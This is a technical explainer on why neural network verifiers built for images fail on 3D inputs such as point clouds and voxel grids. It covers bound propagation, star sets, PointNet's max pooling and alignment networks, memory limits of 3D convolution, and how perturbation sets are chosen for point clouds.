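# Why neural network verifiers built for images fail on voxel grids and point clouds

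## How verifiers work and how 3D data differ from images

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's answer stays the same for every input in a stated set. Researchers developed verifiers mainly for small control networks and image classifiers, and the best verifiers can now handle fairly large image networks. The same safety question applies to networks that take three-dimensional data, such as the laser scan from a self-driving car or a CT scan of a chest. But on these networks, a verifier designed for images will often stop with an error, run out of memory or return "unknown". These failures come partly from how verifiers compute, and partly from a few operations that are common in 3D networks but rare or much smaller in image networks.

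### What a verifier proves

The property that verifiers most often check is local robustness. Take an input x₀ that a network assigns to the correct class t, and a perturbation set, meaning the set of changed inputs that the proof must cover. Write f_j(x) for the network's score for class j; the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

f_t(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every x in the perturbation set and every class j other than t.

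For images, the perturbation set is usually a box called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, in which each pixel may independently change by at most ε. Robustness over this set is called local because a proof for one photograph does not carry over to any other.

Testing individual inputs cannot prove the property. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, note that a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so allowing even two values per pixel gives 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images. Gradient attacks, which follow the network's slope towards a wrong answer, search far more efficiently but can miss errors. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an image of an eight on which 200 steps of a standard attack, with ten random restarts, found no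 error. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

A verifier works on the whole set of perturbed inputs at once. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) breaks the procedure into three steps. First, the verifier encloses the set in a convex shape. Then it passes that shape through the network, layer by layer, to obtain a shape that contains every possible vector of class scores. Finally, it checks whether class t has the highest score everywhere in the output shape. A pixel box is already convex, so the first step requires no computation. When an object rotates, its points move along arcs, which are not convex, so the verifier has to compute a convex shape that encloses them.

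### Sound, complete and "unknown"

The exact set of outputs is usually non-convex and soon becomes too complicated to store, so most verifiers use relaxations, which are simpler sets or pairs of bounds that enclose everything an operation can output. If class t wins at every point of the enclosing set, it also wins on the real outputs inside it. The method is therefore sound, meaning that it never certifies a network as robust on a perturbation set when it is not. If another class wins at some point in the enclosing set, that point may be an artefact of the relaxation that no input produces, so the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample and returns "unknown".

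A complete method always reaches either a proof or a concrete input that changes the answer if it has enough time and memory, but this takes a lot of computation. Many networks apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), to each neuron. For these networks, finding the smallest change that alters the answer is NP-complete, as Zhang, Weng and colleagues note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). They add that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could need several hours for one example on a network with 300 neurons. Their own incomplete method, CROWN, took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. However, CROWN gives a weaker result. It finds a radius within which no change alters the answer, but does not indicate how much larger the true radius is.

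Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, ran an exact and an approximate method on the same problem. They moved a picture of a bell pepper 98% of the way towards an adversarial image, then checked a property of VGG19, a large image classifier, on a tiny set of pictures around that point. The exact method showed that the property was false, while the approximate one returned "unknown". Both took a little over a minute. The approximate method returns "unknown" just as readily for properties that are true.

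The annual verification competition treats unsoundness as a far worse fault than failing to reach a verdict. In 2026, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong verdict lost 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Rounding can also affect soundness, because many proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic while networks run in floating point. Ladner and colleagues warn that counterexamples very close to a decision boundary can change status with the details of execution. Singh and colleagues built their verifier, DeepPoly, to stay sound under rounding and name earlier tools that do not.

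### A small network, bounded by intervals and by lines

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the relaxation that needs the least computation, passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, ignoring how neurons depend on each other. In an affine layer, which computes Wx + b, incoming intervals with centres μ and radii ρ become intervals with centres Wμ + b and radii |W|ρ, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on the two ends of each interval separately. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

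Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, use the example of a network that computes 2x in one neuron and −x in another and adds the two. For x between 0 and 1, the sum is x, so it stays in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 2], because it ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same x.

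Singh and colleagues use a slightly larger network that one can still bound by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and it computes:

- p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂
- r = ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) and s = ReLU(p) − ReLU(q)
- o₁ = ReLU(r) + ReLU(s) + 1 and o₂ = ReLU(s)

The outputs o₁ and o₂ are the scores of two classes, and the property to prove is that o₁ always exceeds o₂.

We first bound each value with an interval. Both p and q lie in [−2, 2], and after the ReLU both lie in [0, 2]. So r lies in [0, 4] and s in [−2, 2], which gives o₁ in [1, 7] and o₂ in [0, 2]. The difference o₁ − o₂ could then be as low as 1 − 2 = −1, so the verdict is "unknown".

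The calculation ignored a dependence in two places. First, it gave r an upper bound of 4, which would require p and q both to equal 2, but p = 2 only when x₂ = 1 and q = 2 only when x₂ = −1. Second, in the final subtraction, it took ReLU(s) to be 0 in o₁ and 2 in o₂, although it is the same neuron. Gowal and colleagues fix the second problem by merging the last affine layer with the difference before applying the intervals. Here that gives o₁ − o₂ = ReLU(r) + 1, which lies in [1, 5], so plain intervals do prove the property after all. But this changes only the last layer, so the upper bound on r is still twice what it should be.

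Linear bound propagation, the method of DeepPoly and CROWN, bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons and puts in numbers only at the end. Affine layers are linear already. For a ReLU whose input z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, both methods use bounds of the form

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1.

The upper bound is the straight line that joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over the range of its input z. The lower bound is the line λz, where DeepPoly uses λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two bounds. If z cannot change sign on the perturbation set, the ReLU is either zero or the identity, so it needs no relaxation. The relaxation therefore loses precision only at neurons whose input can change sign, which practitioners call unstable.

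In the small network p and q both have l = −2 and u = 2, so 0 ≤ ReLU(p) ≤ 0.5p + 1, and the same holds for q. Adding the two upper bounds gives r ≤ 0.5p + 0.5q + 2. Substituting p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂ cancels the x₂ terms and leaves r ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. Since r is never negative, ReLU(r) = r, and o₁ − o₂ = r + 1 lies in [1, 4], which proves the property. Singh and colleagues show that bounding o₁ and o₂ separately and then subtracting brings back the useless lower bound of −1. DeepPoly therefore treats the difference as one more neuron and substitutes all the way back to the inputs.

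| Method | Largest r | Range of o₁ − o₂ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, outputs bounded separately | 4 | [−1, 7] | unknown |
| IBP, last layer merged | 4 | [1, 5] | robust |
| Linear bound propagation | 3 | [1, 4] | robust |
| Exact | 2 | [1, 3] | robust |

On a box of radius ε centered at x₀, the last substitution has a closed form. If the linear lower bound on the difference is w·x + b, its minimum over the box is w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

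A verifier can shrink the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases, for instance by halving an input range or by treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately for one unstable neuron. In a toy steering network from Wang and colleagues, one bisection narrowed the interval bounds from [0, 22] to [2, 20]. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with a search over such cases, called branch and bound. Training the network differently can also tighten the bounds. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers against the classifiers' own interval bounds and found that the networks adapted until the bounds were tight, so the looseness of IBP depends a good deal on the weights.

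### Star sets

Some verifiers keep a description of the whole set instead of bounds on single neurons. A star set has a centre c, a list of generators v₁, …, v_m, and linear constraints on the weights α₁, …, α_m. It contains every point

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, where the weights satisfy Cα ≤ d.

Each generator is one direction in which the inputs or activations can vary. For the small network, the centre is (0, 0), the generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints keep the weight on each generator between −1 and 1.

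An affine layer Wx + b maps a star set exactly. The result is (Wc + b) + α₁(Wv₁) + … + α_m(Wv_m), a star set with centre Wc + b, generators Wv₁, …, Wv_m and the same constraints on the weights. In the small network, the first layer turns the generators into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the possible pairs (p, q) fill a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The interval box for p and q has twice the area and includes the impossible corner (2, 2) that loosened the bound on r.

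The ReLU breaks this pattern because it treats the two sides of zero differently. Tran and colleagues give the example of a pixel with value −1 + α, where α runs from −2 to 2. The ReLU leaves the pixel unchanged when α ≥ 1 and sets it to 0 when α ≤ 1. Plotted against α, the output is a bent line, which no single star set can match because star sets are convex. An exact method must split the set into two stars, one with the added constraint α ≥ 1 and one with α ≤ 1. N unstable neurons can produce up to 2^N stars, so twenty can produce about a million. The approximate method keeps a single star. It introduces a new weight β for the pixel and encloses the bent line in a triangle defined by β ≥ 0, β ≥ −1 + α and β ≤ 0.5 + 0.25α. This adds one weight and three constraints per unstable neuron.

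The triangle has the same slanted upper edge as DeepPoly, but it keeps both lower bounds, 0 and z. DeepPoly must choose one, because its substitution would turn two lower bounds per neuron into exponentially many. A star set can keep both because it passes all its constraints to a linear programming solver. On a mid-sized MNIST network, with about 25 bright pixels per image that could be darkened, Tran and colleagues proved 88 of 100 images robust with approximate stars and 38 with DeepPoly's method. On a smaller network, the counts were 71 and 65. They re-implemented DeepPoly's method in their own tool, so the exact margins are somewhat uncertain.

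A star set whose centre and generators are images is called an ImageStar. Convolution is an affine map, so the verifier can compute its effect on the set exactly, by convolving the centre with the filter and adding the bias, and convolving each generator with the filter alone. The definition does not require two-dimensional input. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) use one template for vectors, images and volumes, changing only the shape of the arrays.

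### Point clouds, occupancy grids and intensity volumes

3D networks take their input in several forms, and the form decides which operations the network contains.

A point cloud is an unordered set of points, each with three coordinates. LiDAR sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, produce point clouds directly. In the standard experiments on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 categories, researchers sample 1,024 points from the surface of each object. Each object is then described by 3,072 numbers, as many as a 32 × 32 colour image. But unlike pixels, which have fixed places in an array, the points can be listed in any of 1,024! orders and still describe the same object.

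An occupancy grid divides space into cells, called voxels, and records only whether each cell contains something. A common resolution is 32 × 32 × 32, or 32,768 cells, most of them empty for a typical object. Many 3D networks convert point clouds to such grids because a grid, unlike a set of points, suits convolution.

An intensity volume is also a voxel grid, but its cells hold measured values, as in a CT or MRI scan. Each value can change slightly, like a pixel's brightness, whereas a cell in an occupancy grid can only switch between empty and occupied. A scan with 128 voxels along each side holds about 2.1 million values, and doubling the resolution along each side multiplies that number by eight, compared with four for an image.

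### PointNet

Most verification work on point clouds has studied PointNet, a network designed to read the points without a grid (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016, *PointNet*). Its classifier works as follows.

1. An alignment network, or T-Net, reads the whole cloud and computes a 3 × 3 matrix. PointNet multiplies every point by this matrix, with the aim of bringing objects into a standard pose.
2. A small stack of layers with 64 neurons each turns every point into 64 features. The weights are the same for all points, and each point passes through on its own.
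3. A further alignment network computes a 64 × 64 matrix from these features, and PointNet multiplies every feature vector by it. A penalty during training keeps the matrix close to orthogonal, so that the multiplication loses little information.
4. More shared layers, of 64, 128 and 1,024 neurons, raise the number of features per point to 1,024.
5. The global max pool takes, for each feature, the largest value over all points. The result is one vector of 1,024 numbers for the whole cloud, whatever the number of points.
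6. Ordinary fully connected layers, with 512 and 256 neurons, turn this vector into class scores.

The max pool makes PointNet's output independent of the order of the points. Qi and colleagues write PointNet's approximation of a function on a set as g(h(x₁), …, h(xₙ)), where h is the shared per-point network and g gives the same result for any order of its arguments. Shuffling the points reorders the rows of feature vectors but does not change the largest entry in each column. Each alignment network has its own max pool, so its matrix is also independent of order.

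Order independence matters a great deal for accuracy. Without alignment networks, the max-pooled version reached 87.1% on ModelNet40, while a plain network that read the points as one long list reached 24.2%, or 45.0% when the points were sorted first. Averaging over the points is also independent of order and would be much easier to verify than taking the maximum, because an average is affine, but it reached 83.8%. Adding both alignment networks raised the max-pooled version to 89.2%, a modest gain for two components that make verification much harder.

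Suppose a cloud has three points and the network computes two features for each, with values (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). Max pooling returns (0.7, 0.9). The point with features (0.5, 0.4) supplies neither maximum, so deleting it does not change the network's output. Qi and colleagues call the points that supply a maximum critical points. They prove that at most K of these points are needed to produce K pooled features, and that the output stays the same if one removes any other points or adds points whose features do not exceed the current maxima. Consistent with this, when they deleted half the input points at random, PointNet lost 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, while VoxNet, a convolutional network on occupancy grids, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%.

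The theorem covers deleting and adding points, so it does not prove robustness to perturbations that move them. If the critical points move, their features change and other points can supply the maxima. Lorenz and colleagues note that the argument does not cover adversarial transformations. The proof also assumes a fixed per-point function h. With the alignment networks in place, h depends on the whole cloud through the two matrices, so a point that supplies no maximum in the main pool can still affect the output by supplying one inside an alignment network.

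Verifiers can already handle the operations in the shared layers, which apply the same affine maps and ReLUs to each point. With 1,344 activations per point, a cloud of 1,024 points produces nearly 1.4 million activations. The global max pool compares about a thousand values at once, whereas an image network typically pools over a handful of neighbouring pixels. The alignment step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the perturbed input, so the exact star-set rule for affine layers, which requires fixed weights, does not apply.

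### Convolution in three dimensions

Voxel networks look much more like image networks. A 2D convolution slides a small filter, such as 3 × 3, across the height and width of an image. At each position, it multiplies the nine pixels under the filter in each input channel by that channel's nine weights, sums the products across all channels and adds a bias. A 3D convolution uses a 3 × 3 × 3 filter, with 27 weights per channel, and slides it along the depth as well. It applies the same weights throughout the volume, so it can respond to a shape at any depth. A 2D network that received the slices of a volume as colour channels would instead combine all the slices in its first layer, with separate weights for each.

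A 3D convolution is affine, like a 2D one, because each output is still a fixed weighted sum plus a bias. The IBP rule therefore still applies, linear bounds pass through the convolution without loss, and star sets map exactly. But the 3D version needs far more arithmetic. With one input and one output channel, and padding at the edges, a 3 × 3 filter on a 32 × 32 image needs 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 multiplications. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter on a 32 × 32 × 32 grid needs 27 × 32,768 = 884,736, or 96 times as many. Qi and colleagues compared PointNet with a voxel network of five 3D convolutions, each with 32 output channels, on a grid of this size. At full resolution, each of those layers produces about a million activations, and each activation passes through a ReLU that may be unstable.

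## Finding out why an image verifier fails on a 3D network

How an image verifier fails on a 3D network narrows down the cause. If it stops with an error before computing any bounds, it probably does not support the input or one of the operations. If it loads the network but runs out of memory or time, the computation is too large. If it finishes and returns "unknown", either its bounds are too loose or the network is not robust. It makes sense to check for these problems in that order, because the tightness of the bounds does not matter until the verifier can load the network and finish.

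### Unsupported inputs and operations

In *PCV*, Sarker, Ahmad and Dwyer (2023) tried to verify PointNet with DNNV, a program that translates networks and properties into the formats of 13 verifiers. They chose two of these, Neurify and Marabou. DNNV stopped with the message "Non-2D convolutions are not supported", so neither verifier received the network. DNNF, a related program that searches for counterexamples, gave the same message.

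The error probably arose because PointNet's shared layers were written as 1D convolutions, although Sarker and colleagues attribute it to the three coordinates of each point. Programmers often write these layers as 1D convolutions of width 1, as Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) do in *3DVerifier*. Such a layer multiplies the features of every point by the same weights. A 2D convolution with a 1 × 1 filter does the same if the points are arranged as an image one pixel wide. Rewriting the layers this way changes no output and would probably have removed this error, although the matrix products in the alignment networks might well have caused another.

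An error message shows which operation the software rejected, but not whether anyone knows how to bound it. Running the verifier on several tiny networks, each containing one suspect operation, quickly shows which ones it rejects. Sometimes changing a setting fixes the problem. MathWorks' documentation for α,β-CROWN describes two ways of handling convolutions, an efficient default that may not support every architecture and a slow alternative that supports more.

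Users can also add a missing operation themselves. The guide *Custom Operators* explains how to do this in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds. The user defines the operation in a form that the library can read, writes a class with the rules for propagating bounds through it, and links the operation's name to that class. The rules are the hard part, and a mistake in them can make the verifier unsound. Two quick tests catch many such mistakes. With a perturbation of size zero, the lower and upper bounds should both equal the network's ordinary output, apart from rounding. With a larger perturbation, randomly chosen inputs from the perturbation set should all produce outputs within the bounds.

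The cause of some failures is harder to identify. Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, could not get α,β-CROWN to work on a 3D U-Net, a convolutional network that labels each voxel of a scan as kidney or background. The tool's developers confirmed that they had never tested it on 3D inputs, but that does not mean it cannot handle them. A U-Net also contains upsampling convolutions and skip connections, which copy the output of an early layer into a later one, and Stuart and Duggirala do not report which operation caused the failure.

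### Memory and time

A verifier that accepts the network may still crash or run until someone stops it. Linear bound propagation, for example, can run out of memory on a convolutional layer with 32 output channels. It bounds each neuron in the layer by a linear function of the input, which needs one coefficient per input value. A 32 × 32 colour image requires 32,768 × 3,072 coefficients (neurons × input values), or about 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. A 32 × 32 × 32 volume requires 1,048,576 × 32,768, or about 137 gigabytes. Both figures cover only the lower bounds.

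Most of these coefficients are zero, because each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the layer's input. A verifier that stores only the coefficients inside the windows needs 27 per neuron after one 3 × 3 × 3 convolution, or about 0.1 gigabytes for the layer. But the windows grow with depth. After five such convolutions, each neuron depends on 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 voxels, and the coefficients for a layer of the same size take about 5.6 gigabytes. In two dimensions, the window would cover only 121 pixels. The verifier can process the neurons in batches to save memory, but this takes longer.

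Mu and colleagues report memory failures on point clouds too. They compared their own tool, 3DVerifier, with 3DCertify, the point cloud verifier that Lorenz and colleagues built on top of DeepPoly, on a machine with 512 gigabytes of memory. 3DCertify terminated after a few of the 100 test clouds on two of the PointNet variants, a nine-layer network with max pooling on 512 points and a five-layer network with average pooling on 1,024 points. It finished on a five-layer network with max pooling on 1,024 points, taking about 21 seconds per step of its search for the largest provable radius.

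Average pooling is the harder case here even though an average is affine and DeepPoly can represent it exactly. This is probably because the exact representation keeps a coefficient for every point, while the bounds on a maximum refer to only a few points. The looser bounds on a maximum can therefore need much less memory.

The perturbation set matters at least as much as the network. Stuart and Duggirala built their own verifier for the 3D U-Net and ran it on scans reduced to 32 × 32 × 32 voxels. For the same network and scan, verification took 44 minutes with one perturbation, did not finish within a week with another, and ran out of memory with a third on a machine with 256 gigabytes. The larger perturbations made more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU enlarges the star set that the verifier carries through the rest of the network.

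When a run fails at this stage, shrinking the perturbation set is a good first experiment. If the verifier finishes on a very small set, too many unstable neurons probably caused the failure. If it crashes even when only one voxel can change, the cause is more likely the size of the layers or how the program stores them.

### Bounds that are too loose

In the last kind of failure, the verifier finishes without an error and well within the time limit, but returns "unknown". On a classifier of four-frame videos, for instance, Tumlin and colleagues proved 7 of 10 cases and got "unknown" for the other 3, although runs averaged under 40 seconds and the limit was 30 minutes.

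One should attack the network before concluding that the verifier's bounds are at fault. If an attack finds a misclassified input inside the perturbation set, the property is false and no verifier can prove it. This happens easily with point clouds. Lorenz and colleagues mention an earlier attack that succeeded 95% of the time by rotating objects in three dimensions by angles as small as 2.81 degrees. If a verifier cannot certify the same network for rotations of 5 degrees, the reason may be that the network is not robust to them.

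If the attack finds nothing, the next step is to find where the bounds become loose. One way is to run a few thousand random inputs from the perturbation set through the network, record the smallest and largest value each neuron takes, and compare the width of this range with the width of the verifier's bounds, layer by layer. Random inputs rarely reach the true extremes, so the bounds will always look somewhat too wide. A sudden jump in the ratio of the two widths indicates the layer where the bounds become loose.

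In PointNet, the most likely cause is the global max pool. Using DeepPoly's pooling bound, which was designed for image networks, Lorenz and colleagues certified 95.1% of correctly classified objects against small rotations when each cloud had 16 points, but only 28.1% when it had 1,024. If the network includes alignment networks, their matrix products may also be a cause. Voxel networks often have neither operation, and their bounds tend to loosen gradually over many layers of unstable ReLUs.

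### Why input size does not explain the failures

One might suspect that 3D inputs are simply too big. The numbers do not bear this out.

| Input | Values in the input | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 colour image | 3,072 | auto_LiRPA's demonstration bounds an 18-layer network |
| Cloud of 1,024 points | 3,072 | 3DCertify finished on one five-layer network and terminated early on another |
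| 32 × 32 × 32 volume | 32,768 | Stuart and Duggirala's verifier took 44 minutes, timed out or ran out of memory |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | The ImageStar method checked VGG19 in a little over a minute |

The point cloud is no larger than the small colour image, and the volume has less than a quarter as many values as the photographs VGG19 classifies.

The number of activations alone is not a reliable guide to whether a verifier will fail. Stuart and Duggirala point out that their U-Net has about 460,000 ReLUs, at least ten times as many as typical networks for small colour images. But VGG19 has about 15 million, and the ImageStar method handled it because the set of perturbed pictures was so small that very few ReLUs could change sign. Stuart and Duggirala's verifier also had more to prove, since a segmentation network labels each of the 32,768 voxels separately.

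Training can also matter more than input size. Lorenz and colleagues let every coordinate of every point move by up to 0.01, about 1% of the object's size. With ordinary training, they could not certify any objects at 64 points per cloud. When they trained a network against its own interval bounds, they certified 94.9% of the correctly classified objects at 2,048 points, an input 32 times larger. The robust network was less accurate, at 77.4% compared with 85.7%.

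Adding points does make verification harder when everything else stays the same, as the fall from 95.1% to 28.1% shows. This is mainly because the max pool then has more values to compare.

### Which tools support 3D data in 2026

Tumlin and colleagues compare 16 verification tools and tick only their own, NNV, in the row for 3D data. This is a useful warning to anyone who expects an off-the-shelf verifier to work. But by 3D data they mean videos and volumes, which NNV handles with a star set for volumes, so the row is not much of a guide to point clouds, for which 3DCertify and 3DVerifier already existed. The row also has no tick for Stuart and Duggirala's verifier, although it handled volumes in 2025.

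It is less clear whether α,β-CROWN supports 3D convolution. The documentation for auto_LiRPA says the library derives bounds for general computational graphs, meaning any PyTorch network built from operations it supports. The project's README, reproduced on the *auto_LiRPA* page of the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists convolutional image networks, max pooling, LSTMs (networks for sequences) and Transformers, but does not mention 3D convolution. The library may still support it, and a one-layer test would show whether a given version does.

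Competition results show how well α,β-CROWN performs on the benchmark networks, but they don't show whether it works on 3D networks either. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, with α,β-CROWN ranked first on all those that counted towards the score. The README also lists a win in each of the four previous years. However, the developers' remark to Stuart and Duggirala suggests that none of the benchmarks they had entered by then used 3D inputs, because the developers would otherwise have tested such inputs.

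Statements about what verifiers cannot do also go out of date quickly. In 2021 Lorenz and colleagues wrote that LiRPA did not support max pooling, and that verifiers based on linear relaxations could not compute efficient bounds for PointNet's alignment networks. The README lists optimised bounds for max pooling from July 2021. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) later extended α,β-CROWN to networks that multiply two varying quantities, such as LSTMs and Vision Transformers. PointNet's alignment step needs the same operation, so α,β-CROWN may now accept it, but the bounds may still be too loose to prove anything.

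### Did PCV verify PointNet?

After DNNV rejected their network, Sarker and colleagues wrote their own program, PCV, and called it the first verifier for 3D vision. They stated that no existing verifier could handle such networks, which was wrong in January 2023. 3DCertify had appeared in 2021 and 3DVerifier in 2022, and they cite neither. The rejection shows only that one popular way of running image verifiers did not work for their network.

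A more serious problem is that PCV does not verify anything in the sense of this subject. Sarker and colleagues do define the reachable set of each layer, meaning all the outputs that the layer can produce from a given set of inputs, and a verifier would have to enclose exactly that. But the algorithm that they give and test never computes such a set. It works like this:

1. Classify a point cloud and compute the gradient of the network's loss, which shows how to change each coordinate to make the answer worse.
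2. Move every coordinate by ε in that direction.
3. Add random Gaussian noise scaled by ε, and clip the coordinates to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Classify the changed cloud, and count how often the network is still right.

Sarker and colleagues ran this on 908 objects at seven values of ε. At ε = 0.20, accuracy fell to 43.1%, below the 50% they chose as the tipping point.

This is a gradient attack with added noise. For each object and each ε, it tries only one of the infinitely many changed clouds in the box of radius ε. Classifying that cloud correctly doesn't show that the network classifies the others correctly, so even 100% accuracy at every ε would not have proved robustness for a single object.

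A successful attack disproves robustness only if the changed cloud lies inside the perturbation set, which PCV does not guarantee. The gradient step moves the coordinates to the edge of the box, and the noise then pushes roughly half of them past it unless the clipping brings them back. When the network misclassifies a cloud from PCV, the error is real, but the cloud may lie more than ε from the original. The accuracy curve is still useful, but only as a rough test of how easily noise and gradients confuse this PointNet.

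### Is the obstacle mostly missing engineering?

For volumes, most of these failures are plausibly just gaps in software. A 3D convolution is affine, and the rules for affine layers are old, so someone only has to write the code.

In fact, a tool that supports only 2D convolutions already has nearly everything it needs. Write x_d for the slice of the volume at depth d, and split a 3 × 3 × 3 filter into three 3 × 3 filters K₁, K₂ and K₃. The output slice at depth d is then

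y_d = K₁ ∗ x_{d−1} + K₂ ∗ x_d + K₃ ∗ x_{d+1} + b,

where ∗ is an ordinary 2D convolution and b is the bias. *Cache-Aware Conv3D Lowering Across Embedded World-Model Decoders* (2026) applies this decomposition to run video models on small devices. Its implementation requires that the filter move one step at a time along the third dimension and that every output channel read all the input channels, and it returns to the ordinary 3D routine in other cases.

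The same rewriting would work for verification. It would not loosen even interval bounds, because the three convolutions take three different slices as input, so each voxel enters a given output only once.

NNV's history also supports the sceptic, since Tumlin and colleagues added volumes by extending the program's existing ImageStar routines for convolution and pooling.

Better engineering also speeds up verification, but only up to a point. Stuart and Duggirala made their verifier about ten times faster by moving the convolutions to a graphics processor and solving the linear programs for different voxels in parallel. They estimate that scans of 512 × 512 × 512 voxels would need at least another thousandfold improvement. Such a scan has 4,096 times as many voxels as the ones they tried to verify, and they had already run out of time and memory on some of those. Faster code alone seems unlikely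 to close that gap. Closing it would probably take relaxations with fewer variables, networks trained to have fewer unstable ReLUs, or perturbation sets that vary in fewer directions.

The sceptic's argument is much weaker for point clouds. DeepPoly had a valid rule for max pooling, and it ran on PointNet without an error, but the rule lost too much information when the pool had a thousand inputs. Better programming could not fix that, so Lorenz and colleagues had to derive a tighter rule. It raised the share of certified objects at 1,024 points from 28.1% to 37.1%, which still left most objects without a proof.

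The alignment networks are hard to verify for a different reason, which is that the verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers. The larger alignment step uses a 64 × 64 matrix, so it needs 4,096 products per point, or about 4.2 million for a cloud of 1,024 points. Each product needs its own relaxation. Image verifiers don't need this kind of relaxation for standard convolutional classifiers, which multiply activations only by fixed weights.

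Finally, a point cloud can gain or lose points, for instance when a passing object blocks part of a laser scan. An image always has the same number of pixels, and image verifiers rely on this. A box around a cloud of 1,024 points, which has 3,072 coordinates, contains only inputs with 3,072 coordinates, so it cannot include a cloud with two points missing. Verifying every reduced cloud separately would mean checking 523,776 clouds for two missing points and more than 178 million for three. Added points are even harder to handle, because a new point can appear anywhere in a continuous region of space.

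## Deciding which changes to a 3D input the proof must cover

A proof of robustness covers only the changes in the perturbation set, which the user chooses before running the verifier. For photographs the usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball, in which every pixel value may change slightly and independently. Such changes are a reasonable model of sensor noise and are hard for people to see. The same formula can be applied to any array of numbers, but among these 3D inputs only intensity volumes contain numbers that behave much like pixel values. The numbers in a point cloud are positions, and those in an occupancy grid record whether each cell is occupied.

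### A small box around every point

If each coordinate in a point cloud may change by up to ε, each point can move anywhere in a cube of side 2ε centred on its original position. Researchers usually scale the object to fit inside a sphere of radius 1 and choose a small ε. Lorenz and colleagues used 0.01, and *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) used 0.005 for its tests on PointNet.

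Such a box is a plausible model of measurement error but a poor model of movement. Turning an object by 3 degrees moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by about 0.052, so the box needs a radius of about 0.05 to contain the rotated cloud. A box that large also contains clouds in which neighbouring points have moved in opposite directions, roughening the whole surface. On clouds of 64 points, Lorenz and colleagues certified 93.5% of correctly classified objects for rotations of up to 3 degrees, but none for the box of radius 0.01 when they trained the network in the ordinary way. The rotation can change a coordinate five times as much, but it depends only on the angle, whereas the box lets all 192 coordinates vary independently.

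Mu and colleagues also verify PointNet for ℓ2 perturbations, where the cube around each point becomes a ball. They define the perturbation set so that every point may move by up to ε. But their printed formula for the bounds multiplies ε by the Euclidean length of all the coefficients together, which is correct only if the points share one budget, meaning that the Euclidean length of all their movements together is at most ε. If 1,024 points each move by 0.01, they need a shared budget of √1,024 × 0.01 = 0.32. A certificate for a shared budget of 0.01 is therefore much weaker than one that covers moving every point by up to 0.01. For ℓ∞ boxes, the shared and per-point limits are equivalent.

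### Hausdorff distance

Studies of attacks on point clouds often measure the size of a change by the Hausdorff distance. For two clouds A and B it is

H(A, B) = max( max over a in A of min over b in B of ‖a − b‖, max over b in B of min over a in A of ‖a − b‖ ).

The Hausdorff distance between point sets A and B is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

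Lorenz and colleagues write that the ε-box corresponds to the Hausdorff distance, but the implication holds in only one direction. If no coordinate moves by more than ε, the Hausdorff distance is at most ε, provided ‖a − b‖ is the largest coordinate difference. However, two clouds can be within ε in Hausdorff distance even when turning one into the other requires moving a point much farther than ε. For example, take one cloud with points on a line at 0, 0.1 and 1, and another with points at 0.05, 0.95 and 1.05. Every point has a neighbour in the other cloud within 0.05, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.05, but one of the two left points in the first cloud must move at least 0.85 to turn it into the second.

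The two sets match, apart from the order of the points, if both clouds have the same number of points and the original points are more than 2ε apart. The cubes are then disjoint, and each must contain exactly one point of the new cloud. Real clouds seldom meet this spacing condition. Among 1,024 points scattered at random over a sphere of radius 1, about a tenth have a neighbour within 0.02.

The Hausdorff distance can also compare clouds of different sizes. Deleting a point with a close neighbour changes the distance very little, but adding a single stray point half a unit from the object raises it to 0.5. The Chamfer distance, another common choice, averages the squared distances to the nearest neighbours instead of taking the largest distance, so the same stray point adds only about 0.25/1,025 ≈ 0.0002.

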